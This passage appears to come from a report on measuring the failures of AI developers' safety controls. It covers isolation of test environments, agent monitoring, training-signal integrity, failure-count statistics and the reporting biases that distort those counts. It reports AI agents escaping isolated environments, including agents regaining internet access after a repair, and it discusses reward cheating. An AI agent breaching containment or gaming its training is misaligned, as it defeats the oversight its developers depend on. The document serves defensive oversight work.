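Brundage and colleagues say auditors would need access to training processes, governance records and staff interviews as well as to models. The auditors would choose their own metrics instead of accepting the company's, which would let them decide what counts as a failure of isolation and apply the same definition at every developer. They would periodically assess what changes slowly, such as safety culture, and automatically monitor what changes quickly, such as software settings. They would also do extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents.

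The periodic assessment could supply the culture score, and the automatic monitoring could supply some of the failure counts. A check of software settings would have caught the missing filter within minutes. Auditors could also treat a sharp rise in failures as grounds for an extra review, instead of waiting for a serious incident.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, graded by how much confidence they provide. At the first level, the best that current practice achieves, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. The researchers want the leading developers to reach the second level soon, which would give auditors more non-public information and a broader view of the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. For now, an audit of a company's failure count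 could show that the company had applied its definitions consistently, but could not rule out that it had hidden information.

### Confidentiality, security, liability and burden

Developers can reasonably object that incident reports contain trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details are legitimately confidential, and suggest that a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The public could receive a redacted report, while directors and sometimes regulators received the full version. Kolt and colleagues would share commercially sensitive information about how companies build their models only with governments. Developers would receive safety information from their rivals only if they contributed their own.

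Both state laws also exempt incident reports from public records requests, and California's law requires officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing reports on. A failure count needs less secrecy than this, because the number of isolation breaches reveals little about how a company trains its models. Rivals might use the number of test runs to estimate the scale of the company's work, but the company could publish the rate of breaches per test run and show both counts only to an auditor.

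Security is a better reason for secrecy. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help another agent or an intruder use the same route. California's legislature justified its exemption similarly, saying disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. Delaying publication until the company has fixed the fault would address much of this risk. But the body that collects the reports also becomes a target, so Kolt and colleagues would require any government recipient to be able to protect sensitive information.

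The objection about liability is harder to answer. The EU's code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal writes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that whether this will hold in practice "remains to be seen". New York's act gives private individuals no right to sue over violations, but exempting a report from public records requests does not necessarily keep it out of a lawsuit. In California, a voluntary report about the missing filter could alert the state to a breach of the company's own framework, for which the attorney general can seek a penalty. To encourage reports of harmless failures, a legislature could promise not to penalise those that a company reports promptly and fixes, with exceptions for concealment and recklessness.

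Developers may also have to report the same event on several forms with separate deadlines. California and New York would accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting requirement if officials designate one. Under the EU's code, a company can combine similar incidents in one report and give less detail about less severe ones.

Requiring a full report on every intermediate failure would be a much heavier burden, particularly for a company whose monitoring finds hundreds. The oil and chemical industries avoid this by reporting the two most serious tiers publicly and keeping most smaller failures internal. AI developers could send a regulator a quarterly table showing how many times each control failed and how many opportunities it had to fail, and write full reports only on the serious failures. A company that already investigates its failures would have most of these numbers.

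## A worked set of paired indicators for an AI developer

A regulator that asked AI developers for quarterly failure counts would first have to specify which failures to count, as would a company that wanted the counts for its own managers. Engineers who work on self-driving cars have rules for choosing safety indicators, and researchers have proposed indicators for AI developers. None of these proposals supplies a leading and a lagging indicator for each of a developer's main controls, but HSE's method can be used to choose them.

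### Safety claims for self-driving cars

UL 4600 is an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars. It is built around the safety case, a structured argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The argument is a tree of claims, with the claim that the whole system is acceptably safe at the top. Narrower claims support it, and the lowest ones rest directly on evidence.

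The standard's safety performance indicators test these claims against experience. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines such an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement is on the wrong side of the threshold, the claim is false and the manufacturer has to revise its argument. If a camera misses 1% of the objects it should detect, that percentage alone is not a safety performance indicator, because whether it is good enough depends on what the car's other sensors would catch.

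Some claims allow for a few failures. A vehicle manufacturer might claim that a certain type of incident happens no more than once per 100 million kilometres. A single incident would not disprove that, so the manufacturer would have to check the rate across the whole fleet. An AI developer can also choose whether its claims allow for failures. One escape would disprove the claim "no agent in a test can reach the internet", but several might be consistent with "agents escape in fewer than one test run in 10,000".

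*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that UL 4600 uses both leading and lagging indicators. The lagging indicators record events such as system-level incidents. The leading ones include unexpected activations of a fail-safe, which HSE would probably call lagging because an earlier control has already failed. Lagging indicators alone do not satisfy the standard. It highly recommends that manufacturers compare the leading metrics' predictions with the later lagging results and recalibrate the leading metrics. A separate chapter highly recommends metrics for safety culture. A company that combined the two recommendations would check its culture metrics against its later failures.

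An indicator catches only some of the ways a claim can fail, so the claim can be false even when its indicator looks good. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the indicators themselves. One monitor flags cases where a high-level claim fails although no indicator lower in the tree gave a warning. Another flags fixes that do not stop a violation from recurring. OpenAI would have triggered the second monitor in July 2026, when its agents got back onto the internet less than two days after staff rebuilt the package server.

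*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and others, 2024) applied this approach to AI. But the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched so far may leave out the most relevant claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises them for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. In aerospace, the safety case also covers engineering decisions made throughout development. Many of the control failures of 2026 happened while developers were training and testing models, so a safety case that covered only deployment would include no claim that a count of those failures could test.

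Feakins and colleagues also object to an earlier paper that, in their reading, treats arguments about organisational culture as relevant only to less capable systems. They suggest the opposite could be true, because a more capable and opaque model may depend more on the organisation around it.

### Risk indicators and control indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different kind of paired indicator for AI developers. A key risk indicator measures how large the danger is, usually through a model's performance on a set of tasks. A key control indicator measures how well the company's safeguards work. The company sets thresholds for both in advance. When a model reaches a risk threshold, the safeguards must meet the corresponding control threshold, and if they cannot, the company stops development until they can.

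The thresholds depend on how much risk is acceptable. In a fictional example, a company whose model reaches 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, must maintain a specified level of security to keep the risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The model's ability, the strength of the safeguards and the acceptable risk are linked, so any two determine the third. Campos and colleagues concede that these quantitative links are still hard to establish.

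This is not a leading and lagging pair, because the key risk indicator usually describes the hazard rather than a control. Both of HSE's indicators would be key control indicators. To measure whether users can get past a model's safeguards, Campos and colleagues suggest using the model's score on a test of such attacks and the number of successful attacks per month. Hopkins would call the first a measure of test failures and the second a count of failures in use. A developer could pair them if it divided the monthly count by the number of exchanges with users.

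Unlike this scheme, HSE's gives no rule for tightening a tolerance as the hazard grows. It only tells companies to revise one that proves too strict or too lenient. This matters for AI developers because each new model can be more dangerous than the last. A developer could tie each tolerance to a key risk indicator. For instance, it might allow 1% of test runs to start without a safety check until a model passes 60% on the hacking benchmark, and none after that.

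HSE wants a company's management to set the tolerances. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should, in principle, set the overall level of acceptable risk, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does by limiting catastrophic aircraft failures to less than one per billion flight hours. They noted in 2025 that no AI regulator had set such a figure and that developers had not set one explicitly either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* uses similar concepts to grade companies' published policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority. Without these, a manager may see an indicator worsen and have no rule for when to act or who decides.

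### What developers have published

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a nuclear plant. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

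Paired indicators could serve as evidence in these reviews, but no developer appears to have published a set that covers its main controls. Some developers may use such a set internally.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, wants a clear boundary between reportable incidents and less severe events such as near misses. It thinks voluntary information sharing generally suits the less severe events better than formal reporting does. Companies would learn more from sharing if they all counted the same events, which requires common definitions.

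### Screening the candidates

This section applies HSE's method to a hypothetical company that trains frontier models and runs them as agents. The company's figures and indicators are illustrative, not a published standard.

HSE offers several questions for narrowing down a list of indicators. They include how often the company can measure something, whether the measure would reveal abnormal conditions before a serious event, and "would you know when this had happened?" For its lagging indicators, the imagined company applies four tests:

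- The event is close to the harm the company fears.
- It happens often enough to give a rate.
- It points to one control.
- People outside the team responsible for the control can detect it.

The last test is stricter than HSE's questions. Campos and colleagues warn that incentives to report good news at each level of management can filter out bad news, so senior managers see only a small part of what they need to know. A team judged by its failure count also has a reason not to look for failures.

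| Candidate | Close to harm | Frequent | Points to one control | Detectable by others | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to third parties | Yes | No | Rarely | Often | Rejected |
| A model's benchmark scores | No | Yes | No | Yes | Rejected, but used to set tolerances |
| Departures of safety staff | No | Sometimes | No | Yes | Rejected |
| Near misses that teams report themselves | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | Rejected as the main count |
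| Breaches of isolation in network records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |

Harm to third parties is the outcome the company most wants to prevent, and the company should investigate every case. But if one in 50 isolation breaches harms a third party, a company with 48 breaches a year would expect only about one harmful case. That case might also involve failures of monitoring, safety training and access control, so the count of harmful cases would not show which of these safeguards had deteriorated.

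Benchmark scores change whenever the company trains a better model, even if every control works as before. The company could also lower the scores by training a weaker model, without repairing anything. The scores are more useful as key risk indicators, which management can use to decide when to tighten the tolerances.

Outsiders can often see staff departures, but people also leave for reasons unrelated to safety, such as better pay or a job closer to home, and even a resignation in protest may not identify a faulty control. Departures are also a poor check on a culture survey because, like the safety allegations at nuclear plants, they may reflect the same distrust of management that the survey measures.

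The company still collects near-miss reports from its teams, because people notice things that software does not detect, but it does not use those reports as its main count of near misses.

### Isolation, step by step

HSE's method starts with what could go wrong. Here, an agent in a training or test run could reach the internet, the company's own systems or other agents when it should not be able to. The incidents of 2026 suggest several immediate causes. Somebody may leave a network route open, an agent may exploit an unknown flaw, or a contractor and its client may misunderstand which connections are closed. A service that many agents share can also connect them to one another.

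The company defines success as every agent reaching only the systems and agents that its run permits, so somebody has to write down what each run permits. Before high-risk maintenance, such as welding near a tank, chemical plants similarly issue a permit that sets out the hazards and precautions. HSE's worked example tracks the percentage of permits that specify these adequately and the percentage of work that follows the permit. For an AI run, the permit could be a short file of allowed connections that software compares with the actual traffic. It could also cover agents that legitimately use the internet, for example by letting them read websites but not edit them.

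For its lagging indicator, the company counts the runs in which at least one agent made a connection that the permit did not allow. It considered three alternatives:

- **Break-ins at other organisations** are closer to harm but too rare.
- **Blocked attempts to leave the environment** are frequent, but each one shows the isolation working. The company reports them separately because they show how hard its agents are testing the barrier.
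- **Individual forbidden connections** would give a misleading total, since one agent stuck in a loop could make thousands.

If 700 agents misbehave in the same run, the company counts one failure, because it counts runs rather than agents, and records the severity separately.

The exposure measure is the total number of runs, broken down by model. UL 4600 similarly requires manufacturers to link indicator data to the version of the system that produced them. Suppose an old model breaches isolation in 0.5 runs per 1,000 and its successor in 3 per 1,000. If the successor's share of runs rises from 10% to 50%, the combined rate rises from 0.75 to 1.75 per 1,000, even though neither model's rate has changed.

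The company then chooses a leading indicator for each of the two parts of isolation most likely to deteriorate: the settings, which people change all the time, and the strength of the barrier compared with the newest model. The first indicator is the percentage of runs whose settings pass an automatic check immediately before the run starts. The second is the percentage of environment types that contain the company's strongest model when it tries to escape. OpenAI now runs exercises like this continuously, with teams of its strongest models trying to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

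The company rejects the percentage of staff trained as an indicator on its own, because training is too far removed from the outcome. It also rejects the percentage of projects moved to its latest security standard. OpenAI had many projects paused in August 2026 until they met its stricter requirements, and this percentage would help managers track a similar move. But once every project has moved, the figure stays at 100% and managers can learn nothing more from it.

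The escape exercises measure test failures. The company lists them as leading indicators, as HSE does with equipment tests at the tank farms, but it does not excuse a bad result just because the record in normal work is clean.

Senior managers set the tolerances and want to know if fewer than 99.5% of runs pass the check before starting, or if any unchecked run has its misuse filters switched off. If an environment type fails an escape exercise, nobody may use it until engineers repair it. Security staff who do not report to the research managers compile the data from network equipment that the agents cannot alter. The data also cover environments built by contractors.

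Suppose that in one quarter the company does 20,000 runs and 19,700 pass the check before starting. That is 98.5%, which is outside the tolerance. The other 300 started without a check. The network records show 12 breaches, or 0.6 per 1,000 runs:

| | Runs | Breaches | Breaches per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked before starting | 19,700 | 7 | 0.36 |
| Not checked | 300 | 5 | 16.7 |
| All | 20,000 | 12 | 0.6 |

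The breach rate is about 47 times as high without the check. Some of that difference may be because teams skip the check when they are in a hurry and also make other mistakes then. But if skipping the check explains all of it, checking every run would have prevented about five of the 12 breaches.

Investigators find that three of the seven breaches in checked runs went through a shared server that the check did not cover, so engineers add the server to the check. In the other four, agents exploited flaws that nobody at the company knew about, in environment types that had passed the latest escape exercise. The exercise was therefore too easy, and the company gives the attacking models more time and better tools. Managers would have been falsely reassured to see that 95% of environment types had passed the easier exercise.

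### Indicators for six controls

The company repeats the process for five other controls. The tolerances apply only to the leading indicators.

| Control | Desired outcome | Lagging indicator | Leading indicators | Tolerance: tell senior management if | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of training and test environments | Agents reach only what their run permits | Runs with a forbidden connection | (a) Runs that pass a settings check before starting (%); (b) environment types that hold in escape exercises (%) | (a) Below 99.5%, or any unchecked run without misuse filters; (b) below 100% | Runs, by model |
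| Monitoring of agents | Somebody stops serious misbehaviour within 30 minutes | Cases of serious misbehaviour that lasted longer | (a) Agent sessions that the monitors read (%); (b) planted cases that staff stop within 30 minutes (%) | (a) Below 99%; (b) below 90% | All known cases of serious misbehaviour |
| Integrity of the training signal | Training does not reward cheating or let graders see hidden reasoning | Training episodes in which either happened | (a) Practice environments in use that have passed review (%); (b) dismissed warnings that prove genuine when others recheck them (%) | (a) Below 100%; (b) above 5% | Training episodes |
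| Evaluation before release | Evaluators find serious problems before people use the model | Serious problems first found in the 90 days after a model passes | (a) Required evaluations finished before first internal use (%); (b) deliberately planted flaws that evaluators find (%) | (a) Below 100%; (b) below 80% | Models launched, with hours of use |
| Protection of weights and access | Only authorised people and agents can reach the weights | Cases of forbidden access granted or left in place | (a) Access reviews done on time (%); (b) hired intruders stopped before they reach the weights (%) | (a) Below 95%, or any late review for the most capable model; (b) below 100% | Active permissions |
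| Control of changes to deployed models | No change weakens a safeguard or causes unexpected harmful behaviour | Changes that did either | (a) Changes with an adequate risk assessment beforehand (%); (b) changes authorised beforehand (%) | (a) Below 98%; (b) below 100% for safeguards | Changes to models, filters and instructions |

An event can appear in more than one row only if more than one control failed. In September 2026, an OpenAI model reached the live internet from an environment meant to be isolated. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The imagined company would record this as a failure of isolation. If the responder stopped the run within another 12 minutes, it would not count as a failure of monitoring.

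The lagging indicator for monitoring is the hardest to collect, because the company may never learn about misbehaviour that its monitors miss. A separate team therefore searches a random sample of old records each month, and anything serious it finds counts as a failure. The monitoring team doesn't choose the sample.

Coverage may also stop being informative. OpenAI's monitoring now covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Once coverage is complete, the planted cases provide most of the useful information.

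Whether a task can be solved belongs in the row on the training signal, because the people who review practice environments are best placed to catch impossible tasks. Such tasks also preceded several of the breaches of isolation, but counting them again under isolation would measure the same work twice. When breaches of isolation rise, the company can look at both rows together.

The evaluation indicator is based on problems that appear after a model has passed its evaluations. OpenAI found several in 2026, when limited internal use of its long-running model revealed failures that its existing evaluations had missed. The 90-day window makes it fairer to compare a new model with one that has been in use for two years. However, a company may launch only a few models a year, so this rate will be much less reliable than those in the other rows. The company also records hours of use, because problems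 have more chances to appear in a heavily used model.

The row on changes follows HSE's indicators for changes to a chemical plant most closely. It would have included the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for excessive flattery. UL 4600 also requires manufacturers to consider whether their indicators need updating when they assess the safety of a software update. This precaution would be useful for an AI developer too, because its filter tests might no longer cover what a deployed model can do once the model has a new tool.

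### Attaching a survey question to one row

A general safety culture score would be hard to compare with any of these rows because it mixes attitudes to many things. A question about a specific action is easier to match to a row. For example, the company could ask its staff, "If an agent set off a serious alert and you could not explain it within 30 minutes, would you stop the run?"

The question belongs with agent monitoring because stopping the run is the last step of that control. It has much less to do with whether somebody closed a network route before the run began. The company asks only people who respond to alerts, since a lawyer's or chip designer's answers would not show how this control works.

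The lagging indicator for monitoring also needs to be split by whether the monitors raised an alert. Suppose the company knows of 40 cases of serious misbehaviour in a year, and 16 lasted more than 30 minutes. In ten of the 16, the monitors raised no alert within 30 minutes, so the responders' willingness to stop the run made no difference. In the other six, somebody saw an alert and let the run continue. The company should therefore compare the survey with six failures out of the 30 cases that had an alert.

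People asked whether they would stop a run may say yes because it is obviously the right answer. At the 62 chemical sites, answers to a question about whether operators had the power to shut down the process predicted almost nothing. The company could add a question about what people have seen: "In the past three months, has anyone on your shift continued a run despite a serious alert that nobody could explain?" Answering this requires less guesswork, but it partly measures past failures, so it may be less useful for predicting new ones.

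The survey answers and the failure count can then agree or disagree in four ways:

| Survey answers | Runs continued after an alert | Likely interpretation | What the company does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Few | The control may be working, but there may have been too few alerts to tell | Checks how staff respond to planted cases |
| Good | Many | Staff lack the authority or means to stop runs, see too many false alarms, or are giving the answers management wants | Interviews the people who handled the alerts and checks what they were allowed to do |
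| Poor | Few | The company has been lucky, software stops the runs without staff, or some failures are missing from the records | Finds out who or what stopped each run and searches for unrecorded cases |
| Poor | Many | Reluctance to stop runs is probably part of the problem, but staff may have become reluctant because managers restarted the runs they stopped | Reviews how managers treated people who stopped a run |

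If survey results are poor but there are few failures, HSE would suspect that the leading indicator is irrelevant. That would be reasonable if software stopped every run automatically. If the software could fail, the answers would still matter, because only staff could then stop the run. The company should keep the question until it has tested what happens without the software.

In the example, 90% of responders say they would stop the run, but runs continued after six of the 30 alerts. In interviews, managers learn that responders need permission from the research manager in charge of the run, and that four of the six alerts came at night when that manager was asleep. The company gives responders the authority to stop any run themselves. If managers had concluded that the staff were not being honest and run a campaign to improve their attitudes, very little would have changed.

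## Whether the counts can be trusted

A developer that adopted indicators like these would count each control's failures every quarter, and its managers would want the counts to fall. But a count can rise or fall without the control getting better or worse, because of chance, better monitoring, a new attitude to reporting, or a bonus that depends on the count.

### When a falling rate may be chance

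Suppose agents at the imagined company escaped from their test environments 6 times in one quarter and 10 times in the next. They ran for 2 million agent-hours in the first quarter and 5 million in the second, so the rate fell from 3 escapes per million agent-hours to 2. Managers want to know whether isolation has improved.

If escapes happen independently and at a steady underlying rate, the number in a quarter follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. When the expected number is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k escapes is λ^k e^(−λ)/k!. This formula can be used to calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of expected numbers reasonably consistent with the observed count. For six escapes, the interval runs from 2.2 to 13.1. Six or more escapes would happen less than 2.5% of the time if the expected number were below 2.2, as would six or fewer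 if it were above 13.1.

| Quarter | Escapes | 95% interval for the expected number | Rate per million agent-hours | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 2.2 to 13.1 | 3 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Second | 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 2 | 1.0 to 3.7 |

The two ranges for the rate overlap heavily, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is real, so a direct test is better. The first quarter had two sevenths of the agent-hours, so if the underlying rate never changed, its expected share was about 4.6 of the 16 escapes. It would have had six or more by chance about 29% of the time, so the fall in the rate is weak evidence of improvement. The fall would have passed the usual 5% threshold only if the second quarter had had three escapes or fewer, which would have been a fall of at least 80%.

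Companies in other industries regularly ignore this problem. In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) studied the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked. In one example, a company with seven injuries in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4, and a larger company with 24 injuries in 6 million hours has a rate of 0.8. The larger company looks almost twice as safe, but the confidence intervals are 0.69 to 2.95 for the smaller company and 0.54 to 1.19 for the larger, and they consider the two records statistically indistinguishable. They calculate that a company needs about 300 million hours worked to justify reporting a rate of 1.0 to one decimal place.

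They also found no discernible link between injury rates and deaths, in data they say covers more than 3 trillion hours of work over 17 years. That would take about 88 million full-time workers, so the figure is probably a mistake, though the intervals do not depend on it. SHP's *Safety Metrics* cites American mining research with a very large dataset, in which traditional lagging indicators did predict later deaths. Even so, such counts may be too noisy to compare two companies.

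The best remedy is to print the interval beside every rate and compare longer periods. The company would need about 39 million agent-hours before the change, and as many after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 3 escapes per million agent-hours to 2. At the second quarter's pace, each period would take almost two years. A company that cannot wait that long should count a more frequent failure or run more tests of the control.

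### What a count of zero permits one to say

Managers are most likely to over-interpret a quarter with no failures. If the expected number of failures is λ, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λ), which falls to about 5% when λ is 3. A count of zero therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the expected number was no more than about three. Dividing by the number of opportunities for failure, n, shows that the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

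If the company had no escapes in 2 million agent-hours, the true rate could still be 1.5 per million, half the rate it measured in the quarter with six escapes. To support the claim that agents escape in fewer than one test run in 10,000, it would need 30,000 runs without an escape. If thirty planted cases all reach a reviewer, the company can conclude only that its monitoring probably misses fewer than one case in ten. A developer that has gone six years without a theft of its model weights can rule out thefts more frequent than about one every two years, provided that the danger has stayed the same and the developer would have noticed a theft.

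The upper limit implied by any count of zero depends on what share of escapes the company would notice. If it would notice only half, the upper limit on the escape rate after 2 million agent-hours with no recorded escapes doubles to 3 per million agent-hours.

### When the company looks harder

Suppose serious misbehaviour occurs in 100 of a company's agent sessions each year. In the first year, its monitors read a random 40% of sessions and recognise every case they read, so the company counts 40. The next year it doubles coverage to 80% and counts 80. The count has doubled even though the agents are no more dangerous and the controls are no weaker.

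Dividing each count by the coverage gives 100 for both years. If the monitors also miss some of the cases they read, the company can use planted cases to estimate the share they catch, and divide by that too. With 80% coverage and monitors that catch 60% of planted cases, the company detects about 48% of all cases.

Dividing the count by the share of sessions monitored gives a reliable total only if those sessions are typical, and a sensible company monitors its riskiest sessions first. Suppose there are 100 cases each year, with 70 in the riskiest 40% of sessions and 25 in the next 40%. If the company monitors the first group in the first year and both groups in the second, the count rises from 70 to 95. Dividing by coverage gives 175 in the first year and 119 in the second, so cases appear to fall by almost a third when the true number hasn't changed.

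Keeping a fixed sample is safer. The company can continue reporting failures in the sessions it already monitored, and report failures in newly covered sessions on a separate line until it has past data to compare them with. If it has stored the old records, it can also run a new monitor on them, as OpenAI did when it searched past training for exposed reasoning.

Late discoveries cause a similar distortion. Anthropic's break-in of January 2026 belongs in the January count, although staff didn't find it until August. But if the company files each failure under the date it happened, recent quarters will look better than older ones because staff have had less time to find the failures in them. To compare quarters fairly, the company could count only the failures that staff found within, say, 90 days and list later discoveries separately.

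### When better teams report more

Counts of failures that software records are easier to trust than counts that depend on people reporting them. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared eight hospital units and found more detected drug errors in those whose members rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. Amy Edmondson had expected units with better leadership to make fewer errors, and sicker patients did not explain the pattern. She concluded that the detected rate depends on both the errors people make and their willingness to report them, and that willingness may matter more when errors have serious consequences. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes managers in the more open units who discussed their own mistakes with staff. In a punitive unit, a nurse who had made an error said she was made to feel like a badly behaved two-year-old.

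Eight units is a very small sample, but larger studies of English hospitals found a similar pattern. *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data* (Hutchinson, Young and colleagues, 2009) analysed the first 18 months of reports to a national system. Hospitals that reported more incidents had better safety culture results in a staff survey. Slips, trips and falls made up a smaller share of their reports, which suggests that their staff were also reporting less obvious incidents.

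Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, examined 148 English hospital trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals. Reporting rates were higher where staff said the trust encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and told them about incidents (0.23), and lower where they said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). Reporting rates had no statistically significant correlation with whether staff had seen an incident in the past month (0.09), and practically no correlation with mortality (−0.01). Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety, although England's regulator was already examining them for that purpose.

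These correlations are small, and most of the variation between hospitals has other causes. But a culture survey checked against reported incidents could easily seem to predict failures when it actually predicted how honestly people report them.

Research in construction shows how large the effect can be. *Construction Workers' Reasons for Not Reporting Work-Related Injuries* (Moore, Cigularov and colleagues, 2013) describes a study by Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti of 37 companies building a semiconductor factory, which compared the companies' official injury logs with injuries reported to the project's insurance scheme. Companies with a poor safety climate left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, against 47% for those with a good one, according to *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*. At those rates, a company with a poor climate and 100 eligible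 injuries would log 19, while a company with a good climate and 50 would log about 26 and appear less safe.

Reports can also be missing altogether. *Nurses’ Perception of Patient Safety Culture in a Referral Hospital* found 214 adverse events at a hospital in Valencia, and none of them appeared in the hospital's official registry.

An AI developer can tell a change in the number of failures from a change in how many get reported if two groups look for failures independently. Suppose security staff find 30 breaches in the network records, and research teams report 20, including 12 of those 30. The teams therefore reported 40% of the breaches that security found. If they also reported about 40% of the breaches that security missed, the true total is about 50 (20 divided by 0.4). This estimate is probably too low, because conspicuous breaches are easier for both groups to find. If the company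 repeats the comparison the next year, it can see whether the total changed, the share reported changed, or both. A rise in the share reported would be a good sign even if it brought in many more reports.

### What happens when pay depends on the number

BP's Texas City refinery paid most of its workforce a bonus based on the performance of the whole site. According to *Thinking about process safety indicators*, cost cutting determined 50% of the bonus and safety 10%, and the safety part depended on recordable injuries. Senior managers had individual contracts that typically gave health, safety and the environment less than 20% of the weight. The safety measures in these contracts covered deaths, injuries and vehicle accidents, but not process safety.

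Even with so little weight, the bonuses seem to have reduced the number of injuries people reported. Before the 2005 explosion, the site's injury rate was a third of the industry average, and in 2004 BP made an extra payment to the entire workforce because the rate had improved so much. Three people died at the site that year, two of them in process accidents, but the injury rate excluded deaths. Losses of containment, which didn't affect anyone's bonus, rose by 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

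The Baker panel recommended that a significant share of managers' pay depend on process safety. Hopkins supports this but warns that people will manage the indicator. He is most worried about activity measures, because a manager can increase the quantity of an activity by reducing its quality. If a bonus depends on how many people complete a course, the manager can shorten the course "in good conscience", whereas understating the number of equipment failures takes some dishonesty.

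An activity measure can reveal little about whether the activity worked. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* found that 85% of the nurses had attended safety training in the past year, but 42% could describe the reporting procedure only vaguely. Knowing the procedure was strongly related to whether nurses reported their exposures, and attending the training was not. Similarly, a manager at an AI developer could cut the escape exercises from two days to two hours and still truthfully record that every environment had been tested.

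People can lower some failure counts in good conscience, although Hopkins is right about a gauge that either works or does not. Of 135 construction workers surveyed by Moore and colleagues, 36 admitted not reporting an injury at some point. The most common reason, given by 26, was that the injury was small. Five wanted to keep a safety bonus. An engineer who dismisses an ambiguous alert as a false alarm may be just as sincere, and a team that searches its logs less often will find fewer failures without lying about any of them.

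The people who are supposed to provide an independent record can also come under pressure. Workforce's *Federal study points to widespread underreporting of injuries on the job* reports that more than half of the occupational health practitioners in a US government study felt pressure from employers to play down injuries or illnesses, and 47% felt similar pressure from employees.

The best protection is not to tie anyone's pay to a failure count if they can influence what gets counted. Hopkins suggests basing each senior manager's goals on what that person controls, so a personnel manager might be responsible for keeping safety-critical jobs fully staffed. At an AI developer, the head of research could be responsible for how quickly teams repair the faults that security staff find. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics* (2015), guidance from an industry-funded body, urges caution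 about tying bonuses to process safety metrics at all. It also tells companies to look more closely when every leading metric is improving, because people may be manipulating the results.

### When agents do more in an hour

The exposure measure itself can change meaning from one quarter to the next. Suppose that between the two quarters in the first example the company adopts a new model that takes twice as many actions an hour and works on each run for twice as long. The same 6 and 10 escapes then give three different trends:

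| Measure of exposure | First quarter | Second quarter | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 6 in 2 million | 10 in 5 million | Down by a third |
| Actions | 6 in 200 million | 10 in 1 billion | Down by two thirds |
| Runs | 6 in 200,000 | 10 in 250,000 | Up by a third |

The right denominator for a failure rate depends on how the control fails. If someone leaves a network route open when setting up a run, each run is one opportunity for failure, however long it lasts. If agents get out by trying one weakness after another, the number of actions is closer to the number of opportunities. The company should choose the denominator before it sees the results, because a manager who chose afterwards could pick whichever made the rate look best. It should also keep the other figures available.

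No denominator can correct for a more capable model, but the company can keep an old model for its escape exercises, just as it can keep an old automated attacker to test its filters. If only the new model escapes, the barrier is no longer strong enough, though it may be no weaker than before. If the old model also escapes from an environment that used to hold it, the barrier has probably deteriorated.

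Reporting the rates for each model separately also helps, but each rate is then based on fewer events. Ten escapes across three models average about three per model.

### One event or 700

Hallowell and colleagues think it is reasonable to treat injuries as independent, since one worker's fall seldom causes another's. This assumption doesn't suit incidents involving copies of the same model, because if one copy can exploit a flaw, the others probably can too, and agents that can exchange messages may pass on information about it.

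Suppose that eight of the ten escapes in the second quarter came from agents that learned of the same flaw from one another, and the other two were unrelated. The company then has three independent events rather than ten. The 95% interval for three events is 0.6 to 8.8, or a fifth to almost three times the observed number. An interval based on ten escapes would make the result look much more precise than it is.

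The worked set of indicators counts runs, so 700 agents failing in one run count as one failure. But when separate runs share a server, a single flaw could still be counted several times. A better rule would be to count all failures through the same flaw as one event until staff believe they have repaired it, and to count any later failure as a new event. Under this rule, OpenAI's agents getting back onto the internet after staff had rebuilt the package server would count as a second event, even if they had used the same method.

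But under this rule, a company that never repaired a flaw would record only one event, however often agents used it. The record should therefore also include the number of agents, the number of outside systems they reached and the time until repair. Before the quarter begins, the company should write down whichever rule it adopts, and it should recalculate earlier quarters if the rule changes.

### Testing a culture survey inside one company

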